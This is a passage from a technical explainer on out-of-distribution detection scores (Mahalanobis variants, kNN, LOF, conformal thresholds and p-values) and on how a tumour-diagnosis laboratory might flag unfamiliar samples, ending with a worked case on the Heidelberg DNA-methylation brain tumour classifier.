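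Laboratories still pool the spread across classes because small classes have too few references to estimate their own. An embedding of 500 numbers has a covariance matrix with 125,250 distinct entries. A class with 8 references varies in at most 7 directions, so its own matrix has no inverse. Even the pooled references can be too few for a good estimate, as in the liver study.

A common remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) rescales each feature to a variance of 1 and then adds 1 to each variance. In the single-class example, adding 1 to the variances of 4 and 0.25 gives 5 and 1.25, and both points then score 1.79. A larger constant further reduces the effect of the class's shape, so (4, 0) would get the higher score, as it does in ordinary distance.

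The Mahalanobis distance suits classes that form a single oval cloud, ideally with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Lee and colleagues justify assuming Gaussian classes on the grounds that, if every class is Gaussian and all have the same covariance, the correct class probabilities take the form of a softmax. But a network can have a softmax output without Gaussian features. If a class consists of two subtypes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), its average is (0, 0), where it has no samples. An input there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero but a kNN distance of about 3.

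Sun and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of each class were normally distributed and found that they weren't. With thousands of images, such a test can detect even harmless deviations, so this result alone doesn't show that the deviations make the score less accurate. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) provides better evidence by connecting the deviations to detection errors. In several networks, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more than a Gaussian model would predict. Inputs with longer embeddings got higher OOD scores, whether or not they came from outside the training distribution.

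Their remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the score. On SwinV2-B, a strong image transformer, this reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a test set cleaned of familiar images. It also helped with very simple inputs, such as blank and single-colour images, which often produce short embeddings. The plain Mahalanobis distance missed many of these. Before the change, SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with such artificial images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each. It failed none afterwards.

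Class labels may matter less than the class-wise formula suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) measures distance using one average and one covariance matrix for all training data, and reports almost the same detection performance as the original version. This helps when a collection lacks reliable labels. But a single average can lie between classes, and an unfamiliar input that falls there would look typical.

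### Subtracting variation that all classes share

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined why the Mahalanobis distance often misses inputs from classes similar to the known ones. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. The CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions where the embeddings varied most. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions added so much to the total distance that they hid the difference.

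The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, M₀(z), which measures how far the input lies from the average of the whole collection, using the covariance of the whole collection. The score is

min over c of M꜀(z) − M₀(z).

Suppose two equally large classes have averages of (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both features. The first feature separates the classes. The second, which might be brightness, varies in the same way in both. When the classes are combined, the average is (0, 0) and the variances are 10 and 1.

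| Input | Squared distance from nearest class | Squared distance from whole collection | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 3), a known class with unusual brightness | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 30), extreme brightness | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

The plain score cannot separate the first two inputs, but the relative score can, because it cancels the contribution of brightness. However, the relative score also gives the input with extreme brightness, which the plain score would easily flag, the same score as the one that is only somewhat unusual. Subtraction helps detect new classes that lie between known ones, but it can hurt detection when inputs are unusual in a feature that all classes share.

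In the experiment with small photographs, the relative version raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. On a task with bacterial DNA sequences, the AUROC rose from 53.1%, close to chance, to 69.0%. The gains were also large for general pretrained models with no further training. With one language model, the AUROC for detecting requests outside a set of known topics rose from 75.5% to 92.0%.

The advantage often disappeared after fine-tuning, which is further training on the classifier's own classes. For an image transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain version reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the shared features that caused the problem, leaving less to correct.

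The relative Mahalanobis distance was also more stable during training. On the DNA task, a convolutional network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between two points in training, while the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative version rose with accuracy and then levelled off. A laboratory that uses the plain version should therefore recheck its detector after further training, even if the classifier has improved.

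### The angle to a class direction

An embedding can also store each class as a direction from the origin. Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, train a network so that the embeddings of each class lie close to a single line through the origin. To find this line, the program stacks the class's embeddings as the rows of a matrix and computes its first singular vector v꜀. This is the unit vector whose line has the smallest total squared distance to the embeddings. The OOD score is the smallest angle between the input and any of these lines:

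θ(z) = min over c of arccos(|v꜀ · z| / ‖z‖).

If a class's line runs along the first axis, an embedding of (10, 1) has an angle of 5.7 degrees and an embedding of (1, 1) has an angle of 45 degrees. The embedding's length doesn't affect the angle, so (0.1, 0.01) also has an angle of 5.7 degrees. The score needs only one vector per class and has no setting, such as k, that a laboratory would have to tune on foreign examples.

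Without the special training, the score can be badly wrong. For the five references in the kNN example, the first singular vector points along the diagonal. The query at (3, 3) lies on that line, so it gets an angle of zero even though it is far from every reference, while the reference at (1, 0) gets 45 degrees. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues changed the last layer of their network to produce suitable embeddings, so a laboratory cannot expect the same results from applying the score to a finished classifier.

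### Correcting for uneven density

When some classes are tightly packed and others are spread out, a single kNN threshold loose enough for the spread-out classes also accepts inputs that lie well outside the tight ones. The local outlier factor (LOF), introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

1. For each reference, find the distance to its k-th nearest other reference.
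2. Find the input's k nearest references. For each of them, take either its distance to the input or its own distance from step 1, whichever is larger.
3. Average these k values. The local density ρ of the input is 1 divided by this average.
4. Compute the local density of each neighbour in the same way, average these densities, and divide by the input's density.

A result near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings. With N for the set of k neighbours,

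LOF(z) = (1/k) · Σ ρ(o) / ρ(z), summed over each neighbour o in N.

Suppose a tight class has references at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line, and a loose class has references at 10, 11, 12 and 13. With k = 2, two new inputs score as follows:

| Input | Distance to second-nearest reference | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, well outside the tight class | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 14, just beyond the loose class | 2.0 | 1.3 |

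The input at 14 looks more out-of-distribution by kNN distance, but the input at 1.2 looks more so by LOF, because it lies nine times as far from its nearest reference as the references in that class lie from each other.

LOF can also be too strict around a tight class. An input at 0.5 is only 0.2 from its nearest reference, but its LOF is 1.7, higher than that of the input at 14. If a new batch of chemicals shifts all measurements slightly, LOF would flag samples from tight classes first. Duplicate references make this worse, because a neighbour with k exact copies in the collection has infinite local density.

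In the one direct comparison, by Sun and colleagues, LOF wrongly accepted 40.1% of foreign images on CIFAR-10, against 11.1% for kNN distance. LOF adjusts for differences in density across the reference data, but there was little difference to adjust for in this test, since every class had 5,000 training images and the network's training had pulled each class together. Collections of tumour samples are usually much less even, so the result may not apply to them.

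### How the scores compare

The original papers all reported large improvements, but they used different networks, test sets and extra steps. Lee and colleagues detected 96.4% of house-number photographs with a network trained on CIFAR-10, while accepting 95% of familiar images. To do this, they combined several layers of the network and slightly adjusted each input before scoring it. With the Mahalanobis distance alone, they detected 54.5%.

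Four years later, Sun and colleagues found that kNN distance was better on average. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, it accepted 29.2% of foreign images, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on house numbers, accepting 9% compared with 28% for kNN, but worse on photographs of scenes, accepting 84% compared with 48%.

The broadest recent comparison is by Müller and Hein, who tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet against five collections of foreign images. Averaged over all networks, the share of foreign images accepted was as follows:

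| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ (class-wise, unit-length embeddings) | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit-length embeddings | 38.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| kNN distance | 48.9% |

Mahalanobis++ beat kNN distance on all 44 networks. Since both scores use unit-length embeddings, the advantage must come from the class averages and the covariance matrix. ImageNet has about a thousand images per class, which is far more data for estimating these than most medical collections provide. Müller and Hein also compared the scores on eight networks trained on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis++ was again the best on average, with 44.1% against 50.9% for kNN, but kNN was ahead on one network by less than 0.1 percentage points.

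Müller and Hein also found three networks on which normalising the Mahalanobis distance, by dividing each embedding by its length, made detection worse. Two of these were transformers whose embedding lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, so the division discarded information without correcting anything. On the larger of the two, normalisation raised the share of foreign images accepted from 21.0% to 23.9%.

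The training method can matter more than the network's design. Two studies tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after ordinary training on ImageNet. In Sun and colleagues' 2022 study, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 87.4% of foreign images and kNN accepted 54.7%. In Müller and Hein's 2025 study, the order was reversed, with the Mahalanobis distance accepting 49.5% and kNN 67.8%. The newer network was more accurate and the test collections were partly different, so the cause is hard to isolate. When Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed almost completely, accepting 95.5% of foreign images, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 44.5% and kNN 47.0%.

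The relative version also had mixed results. It was slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on average, but on the ordinary ResNet-50 it accepted 62.5% of foreign images, while the plain version accepted 49.5%. One possible reason is that the subtracted distance itself helps identify foreign images. The single-average detector in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* uses only this distance and still works well, at least for inputs that differ strongly from the training data.

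The plain Mahalanobis distance still performs poorly on small networks when inputs are close to the known classes. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 68.8% for it on a standard set of near-OOD tests. The paper's method, which adjusts the covariance matrix during use, raises this to 79.8%. It also improves the relative Mahalanobis distance, so the subtraction used in that version had not removed every problem with the covariance estimate.

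Many differences between scores are too small or too inconsistent to guide a choice. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier grouped scores that they could not separate statistically. With their transformer, the top-ranked groups were largest for foreign images similar to the training data. They also describe a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, which tested 24 methods on tissue sections, endoscopy and brain scans. Methods that worked well on ordinary photographs often failed on these medical images, while scores based on internal features usually did better than scores based on class probabilities. This supports using distance in medicine, but it is also a reason not to choose a medical score by its ImageNet ranking.

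Combined scores try to avoid the choice. In COMBOOD, Rajasekaran and colleagues add a kNN score and a Mahalanobis score. With the sign reversed so that higher means less familiar, and without a constant that is the same for all inputs, their formula is

√n · log(rₖ) + M/2,

where n is the number of features and M is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a single average. The kNN part uses the last inner layer. The Mahalanobis part uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, so it can pick up differences that have disappeared by the last layer.

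On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the AUROC compares with kNN alone as follows:

| Training data | Type of foreign image | kNN distance | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near-OOD | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD | 98.0% | 98.4% |

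The paper claims better results for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, but its figures for CIFAR-100 show worse results on near-OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis part reached only 70.8% there, so adding it to a better score lowered performance. The two parts could differ greatly on individual datasets. With the CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis part reached 98.8% on house numbers and 60.4% on handwritten digits, while kNN distance reached 84.2% and 82.4%. On both datasets, the combined score's result was between those of its two parts.

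The formula's weights also do not depend on the data, which Rajasekaran and colleagues list as a limitation. With 512 features, doubling the kNN distance adds about 16 to the score, regardless of how widely distances vary in a collection. Their comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++, so it doesn't show that combining two scores is better than normalising one.

### A first choice

For a neural network with many labelled references in every class, Mahalanobis++ is a good place to start. It has the strongest results across a wide range of image networks, needs little storage, and has no k to choose. The laboratory should have many more references than embedding dimensions, or reduce the number of dimensions first. It should also compare the normalised and plain versions, because normalisation made detection worse for a few networks.

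kNN distance is the safer start when classes are small, contain several subtypes or have uncertain labels. It also lets a specialist look at the nearest cases. These conditions are common in tumour diagnosis, where a k of about 5 protects against a few wrong references and stays below the size of most classes. A laboratory can test both scores on its own samples at little extra cost, as Alom and colleagues did with theirs.

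The relative Mahalanobis distance is worth trying with a general pretrained encoder when new classes are likely to resemble known ones. It can miss inputs that are extreme in a shared feature, so it should be used alongside a plain distance. LOF may help if classes differ greatly in density and the laboratory has removed duplicates. Only developers who can retrain the classifier can use the angle score.

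The laboratory should combine scores only after each one works on its own. If one score is much weaker on the expected kind of foreign input, as in the near-OOD test on CIFAR-100, it would be better to leave it out.

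## Turning a distance into a quality flag

A distance of 3.61 means little until the laboratory knows how far familiar samples usually lie from the references. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that any practical detector needs a threshold and a fallback for inputs beyond it, such as asking a person. It leaves open how to choose a good threshold when nobody knows what the foreign inputs will look like. The usual solution is to choose an acceptable rate of false flags and set the threshold to match.

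### Setting the threshold

The laboratory first scores its calibration set. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs that someone has altered to fool a classifier, gives a simple rule. With n calibration scores and a tolerated false-flag rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 199 calibration samples and a rate of 5%, k is 190. The laboratory sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the 190th and flags any new sample that scores higher. If k is larger than n, there are too few calibration samples for the chosen rate, and the rule flags nothing. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 samples and a rate of 1% needs at least 99.

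Using the references' distances to one another instead of a calibration set can produce more false flags than intended. Rainey and colleagues did this with their radar images, aiming for a false-flag rate of 1%. The rate on new images prepared in the same way was slightly higher in 11 of 12 combinations of network and k (here the number of neighbours). The new images showed the vehicles from a slightly steeper angle than the training images, which may explain part of the excess.

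Such a threshold is often too strict because the network has trained on the references. Training pulls examples of a class together, so they end up closer to each other than a new sample of the same class will be to them. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) warn in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* that new inputs then look unusual. They use training data for the intermediate steps of their detector but held-out data for the final threshold. Over 12 tests, this version detected an average of 98.1% of foreign images, about the same as the version that used training data throughout.

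The references can also give a threshold that is too loose. Suppose a detector scores each sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest reference, and many tumour types in the collection have exactly five references. Each of these references has only four others of its own type, so its fifth neighbour belongs to another type and its score is high. A sample from a new patient with the same tumour can be matched to all five, so its score is much lower. The references' inflated scores raise the threshold, and the detector accepts foreign samples it should flag.

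A separate calibration set can also contain a few unnoticed foreign samples. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies this problem. If 5 of the 199 samples are foreign and have the highest scores, the 190th score is too high a threshold. The detector then flags only 2.6% of familiar samples (5 in 195) instead of 5%, and it misses more foreign ones.

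Deleting every suspicious calibration sample has the opposite effect. If all 199 samples are genuine and the laboratory removes the 10 with the highest scores, the same rule flags 9.5% of familiar samples. Bashari and colleagues instead ask an expert to examine the highest-scoring samples, perhaps 50, and remove only those the expert confirms as foreign.

### The conformal p-value

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. The conformal p-value also shows how unusual a sample is compared with the calibration set:

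p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 199 calibration scores are at least as large as the new sample's score, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. Flagging every sample with a p-value of 0.05 or less is the same as using the 190th smallest calibration score as the threshold, apart from ties.

The formula comes from ranking the new sample by score together with the 199 calibration samples. If the new sample is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. Its p-value is 0.02 or less only if it takes one of the top four places, and the chance of that is 4/200. The same reasoning works for any other cut-off. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make false flags rarer.

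The 1 in the numerator counts the new sample itself. Without it, a sample that scored higher than the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, which would imply that no familiar sample could score that high. With 199 calibration samples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration samples and the new familiar sample is equally likely. Independent samples from the same source satisfy this assumption. It fails when the calibration samples come from one hospital and the new samples from another, or when the incoming samples have changed since the calibration data were collected. The argument also requires the laboratory to fix the embedding, the references and the scoring formula without using the calibration samples.

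*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the chance of flagging an in-distribution sample is at most α. (Low scores are the suspicious ones in that paper, so the inequality in its formula points the other way.) This guarantee holds for any score. With α set to 5%, a detector that gave every input a random number would flag 5% of familiar samples, but it would also catch only 5% of foreign ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) likewise notes that controlling false alarms does not limit the share of unsafe language model inputs that a detector misses. Measuring how many foreign samples a detector misses requires testing it on foreign samples.

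A p-value of 0.02 means that at most 2% of familiar samples would get a p-value this low. It does not mean that the sample has a 2% chance of being familiar, because that chance also depends on how common foreign samples are.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 5% false-flag rate is an average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have collected, so the true rate for the one it has may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues describe this variation. When no scores are tied, the true rate follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

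For 199 samples and a target of 5%, the parameters are 10 and 190. The true rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about one laboratory in ten would unknowingly have a rate above 7%. With 1,999 samples the standard deviation is 0.5 points.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a target of 10% for each, and measured the true rate on the remaining photographs. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and their distribution closely matched the predicted one.

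A laboratory can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a lower cut-off. With 199 calibration samples, flagging at 0.03 instead of 0.05 makes it more than 90% likely that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-value itself, so that the protection holds for every cut-off at once. With 1,000 calibration samples, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Both methods reduce the number of foreign samples caught.

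The threshold's stability depends on the number of false flags expected in the calibration set, which is the number of samples n times the target false-flag rate α. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets a threshold only where this number is at least 25. By this rule, a 5% target needs 500 calibration samples and a 1% target needs 2,500. The true rate then typically differs from the target by about a fifth, so a 5% target might give a true rate of 4% or 6%.

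### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold can give the right false-flag rate overall but very different rates across classes. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of samples from a common tumour type, which lie close together, and 20% from a rarer type, which are more spread out. If the common type is five times as frequent, the overall rate is 5%. At a specialist hospital that sees the two types equally often, the same threshold flags 11%.

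*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in an image classifier. The false-flag rate differed between classes, and the overall rate moved away from its 5% target under simulated changes in the mix of classes. The shift was only about one percentage point, but it can still mean many extra flags because familiar inputs usually far outnumber foreign ones.

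They fix this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class. This evens out the rates but makes the check depend on the classifier's prediction. If the classifier misclassifies a sarcoma as a brain tumour whose samples are widely spread, the detector will apply that tumour's loose threshold and may accept the sarcoma.

Haroush and colleagues describe a test that doesn't need the classifier's predicted class. The program computes a p-value for each class, using only that class's calibration samples, and flags the input if the largest p-value is at most α. The false-flag rate stays within α because the largest p-value is never lower than the p-value for the input's true class.

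They also test the input against the predicted class alone, so a familiar sample that the classifier gets wrong may be flagged. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and the target is to flag 5% of familiar samples, the share flagged could reach 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%. Some of these extra flags are useful because they mark wrong answers.

One small class can stop the test that uses the largest p-value from flagging any input. A class with 8 calibration samples cannot give a p-value below 1/9, or about 0.11. The largest p-value over all classes is then at least 0.11, so the detector flags nothing at the 5% level. Tumour collections often have classes this small. Alom and colleagues, for example, had 597 in-distribution test samples for a 91-class network, fewer than seven per class on average.

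A laboratory should start with one global threshold and record how often that threshold falsely flags samples from each family of related tumours. If a family has several hundred calibration samples and its false-flag rate is far from the target, the laboratory can set a separate threshold for that family. The program should then choose each new sample's family from its nearest references, so that the check stays independent of the classifier. The laboratory should measure the false-flag rate again with this step included.

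### Why most flags can be false

Take 10,000 inputs of which 2% are out-of-distribution, and a detector that catches 93% of these while flagging 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 186 | 14 | 200 |
| In-distribution | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 676 | 9,324 | 10,000 |

Only 186 of the 676 flags are right, or 27.5%. In general, if a share π of inputs is foreign and the detector catches a share d of them, the share of flags that are right is

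πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

With the same detector, this share would be 67% if 10% of inputs were foreign and under 4% if 0.2% were. A laboratory therefore cannot take the figure from a published test, where foreign samples are often as common as familiar ones.

The flags are still useful when 27.5% of flagged inputs are foreign. A flagged input is almost 14 times as likely to be foreign as an average one, and only 0.15% of unflagged inputs are foreign. But a reviewer has to examine between three and four flagged inputs for each foreign one found.

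When samples arrive in batches, the laboratory can limit the share of false flags directly. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many cases at once, works with conformal p-values. For a batch of m samples and a tolerated share q of false flags, the program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m, and flags the first r samples. On average over batches and calibration sets, the share of flags that are false is then at most q.

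This procedure needs a large calibration set. In a batch of 100 samples with q at 20%, the limit is 0.002 for the lowest p-value, 0.004 for the second and 0.006 for the third. With 199 calibration samples, no p-value can be lower than 0.005, so the procedure can never flag just one or two samples, even if only one or two are foreign. With 999 calibration samples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure can flag a single sample.

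### What the reviewer should see

When an input is flagged, users should check the classifier's answer rather than discard it, because it may still be right. On real radar images, the most accurate of Rainey and colleagues' four selected networks classified 78% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 92% of the unflagged ones. For the least accurate network, the figures were 52% and 76%.

What the reviewer should do next depends on both the classifier's confidence and the distance. For a tumour classifier, the four combinations could lead to the following actions:

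| | Close to the references | Far from the references |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Report the class after the usual comparison with the tissue and the patient's history. | Do not report the class yet. Check the sample's identity and processing, then ask a specialist whether the tumour could be a type that the classifier doesn't cover. |
| **Low confidence** | Look at the leading classes. If they belong to one family, report the family. Otherwise order a test that distinguishes them. | Report the sample as unclassified. Repeat the measurement if its quality is doubtful, and otherwise look for a diagnosis by other methods. |

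High confidence at a large distance is the most dangerous combination, because without the distance check the laboratory would have reported the answer. A working detector would put the sarcomas that scored above 0.9 in a brain-tumour classifier in this category. Otherwise, they would appear in the "close" column with nothing to show that they were outside the training distribution.

The table assumes that the nearest references are good samples. A sample that resembles known bad ones, such as those with degraded DNA, needs a separate flag because it calls for a new measurement or new tissue. A sample flagged "unfamiliar" may be a good measurement of an unusual tumour, in which case repeating the measurement would waste time and tissue.

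Bad samples lie close to one another, so the program should check for them first and base the "unfamiliar" flag on the distance to good references only. It should also raise this flag, and show the tumour type's name beside it, when a sample closely matches a type that the classifier doesn't cover.

Every flag should come with a reason. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) argue that people find it hard to act on a rejection without one. Their detector measures how far an input lies from its counterfactuals, which are versions of the input changed just enough to make the classifier give a different answer, and it can show these to the user. The nearest references show a reviewer more directly why a sample looks unfamiliar, since a counterfactual mainly shows what separates one known class from another.

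A useful report would list the five or so nearest references, with the label, distance, hospital and instrument type for each. It should also give the usual distance between samples with the same label. Even a sample far from every reference has nearest neighbours, and if all five are glioblastomas, a reviewer could mistake the list for a diagnosis unless the report makes clear that they are far away. If all five come from one hospital or one type of instrument, the match may reflect how the laboratory handled the sample.

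The p-value is best given as a count, such as "3 of 199 familiar samples were at least this far away". This is easier to interpret than a distance of 0.37 and harder to mistake for the chance of an error.

### What flags cost

Each flag takes a reviewer's time and delays a result. If a review takes half an hour, the 676 flags in the example take 338 hours, of which 245 go to familiar samples. Further tests may use up tissue that the patient cannot easily provide again. A global threshold tends to flag rare and variable tumour types more often, so patients who have them face more delays and further tests, even when the classifier was right.

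The laboratory has to weigh the work of reviewing flagged samples against the harm of missing foreign ones. Suppose a stricter threshold flags only 1% of familiar samples but catches 80% of foreign ones instead of 93%. Flags fall from 676 to 258, but missed foreign samples rise from 14 to 40, which is one more miss for every 16 reviews saved. If a wrong diagnosis does more harm than 16 extra reviews, as seems likely for a brain tumour, the looser threshold is better.

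This calculation assumes that reviewers examine every flag with equal care. When nearly three in four flags are false, reviewers may start to dismiss them. If they ignored a random half of the 676 flags, they would find 93 of the foreign samples. They would find 160 with the stricter threshold if they examined every flag. The looser threshold is therefore better only if reviewers examine most of its flags.

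Guarrera and colleagues describe a related danger for systems that accept inputs from the public. An attacker could submit many inputs that cause false alarms, leading the operators to make the detector less sensitive, which would let real foreign inputs through.

Two levels of warning can reduce the reviewers' workload. A p-value of 0.01 or less could hold the report until a specialist signs it off, while one between 0.01 and 0.05 would only add a note and the list of nearest references. In the example, reports on about 98 familiar samples would then be held, instead of 490. The laboratory should also record what each review found and tell reviewers how often the flags at each level were right. If almost none of the notes lead to a changed diagnosis, the laboratory can drop that level so that reviewers can focus on the stronger warning.

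## A worked case from tumour diagnosis

University Hospital Basel uses its reference-matching service, EpiDiP, in routine diagnosis. Pathologists there read the result alongside that of the Heidelberg brain tumour classifier. Both methods start from a DNA methylation profile, which records the fraction of DNA copies that carry a methyl group at each measured site. The profile keeps traces of the cell the tumour grew from, so it can often also show which organ a metastasis came from.

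### How the Heidelberg classifier computes its score

In *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018) built the 91-class version from 2,801 samples, with at least eight per class. They grouped the tumours by methylation profile and compared the groups with the World Health Organization's list of brain tumours. Of the 82 tumour classes, 29 each matched a single type on the list, 29 were subdivisions of a type, and five had no counterpart.

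The classifier is a random forest of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the methylation values and then assigns the sample to one class. The raw score of a class is the share of trees that assign the sample to it. Raw scores are hard to compare across classes, because a true member of one class may typically get 0.8 and a true member of another only 0.5. A second model, a multinomial logistic regression, therefore converts them into calibrated scores, which add up to 1.

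If the calibration is good, about 90% of samples with a top score of 0.9 belong to the predicted class. But this holds only for samples from the 91 classes, because the calibration used no others. Every tree must also assign a sarcoma from outside these classes to one of them, and the calibration does not correct for this.

Laboratories interpret the calibrated score with several cut-offs:

| Highest score | Usual interpretation |
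|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | A match. Within a family of related classes, 0.5 is enough for one class if the family's scores add up to at least 0.9. |
| 0.84 to 0.9 | Formally no match, but some laboratories accept it. |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | No match, though the leading class may be a useful clue if the sample has few tumour cells or poor DNA. |
| Below 0.3 | No match. |

Capper and colleagues chose 0.9 as a common threshold for all classes. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* gives 0.84 as the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity for the original classifier. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, ran the newer version 12.8 on 75 children's brain tumours in Qatar. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.84 increased the number of tumours that matched a subclass, the most detailed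 level, from 44 to 51.

The 0.84 cut-off probably has no special meaning for version 12.8, which has different classes and a new calibration. Sill and colleagues calculated the cut-off with the best trade-off for each of its subclasses, and the highest was 0.77. They still recommend 0.9, applied to families rather than subclasses, partly because it is easy to communicate. All these values come from samples of known classes, so they reflect how well a cut-off separates one known class from the others, not how well it rejects a tumour that belongs to none of them.

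### The samples without a match

Capper and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,104 new tumours, which included more rare and difficult cases than a hospital normally sees. The results were as follows:

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.9, same diagnosis as the pathologists | 838 | 76% |
| Score of at least 0.9, pathologists changed their diagnosis to fit | 129 | 12% |
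| Score of at least 0.9, pathologists kept their diagnosis | 10 | 1% |
| Score below 0.9 | 127 | 12% |

The pathologists re-examined only the 139 disagreements, so the test could not reveal errors that they and the classifier shared.

The share without a match varies between hospitals. Hench and colleagues cite a later study in which only about two-thirds of cases got a high-confidence score. In Qatar, 16 of the 75 brain tumours (21%) scored below 0.9 even at the broadest level of version 12.8.

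Capper and colleagues mapped the 127 unmatched tumours together with the references using t-SNE, which, like UMAP, turns each profile into a point on a plane. Many unmatched tumours lay at the edge of a known class or away from all of them, often beside other unmatched tumours. The ten tumours with a high score but a different final diagnosis also tended to lie at the edge of a class or away from the classes. Ten cases are few, but they are the kind that a distance check should catch, because they could not be identified from the classifier's confidence.

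Two of the unmatched tumours lay side by side on the map. Both came from girls, looked alike under the microscope, and had many extra copies of the same short stretch of chromosome 6. No other tumour in the study had this change. One of the five genes in that stretch, PLAGL1, belongs to the PLAG family, and version 12.8 of the classifier has a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of PLAG-family genes. The two girls' tumours probably belonged to a type that the older classifier had no class for.

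### What version 12.8 changed

Sill and colleagues published version 12.8 of the classifier in *Cancer Cell* in February 2026. They trained it on 7,495 profiles and grouped its 184 subclasses into classes, families and superfamilies. Laboratories around the world had uploaded more than 160,000 profiles to the Heidelberg website, and many matched none of the 91 older classes. The researchers regularly drew t-SNE and UMAP maps of this growing database, looked for new clusters, and checked them against genetic and clinical data. They also grade the evidence for each subclass, giving the lowest grade to those supported only by a cluster in such a map.

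In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest, version 12.8 named the correct subclass for 95% of samples. Most errors were between closely related subclasses, and the distinction between these often does not yet affect treatment. Eight of the paper's authors are founders and shareholders of a company that develops and sells the classifier, so independent tests such as the one in Qatar are important.

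Sill and colleagues also compared the two versions on 97,213 tumours that version 12.8 gave a subclass score of at least 0.7. The older version scored only 79,749 of them (82%) that high. The comparison favours the new version because it leaves out every tumour that only the older version could classify and includes the new version's training data.

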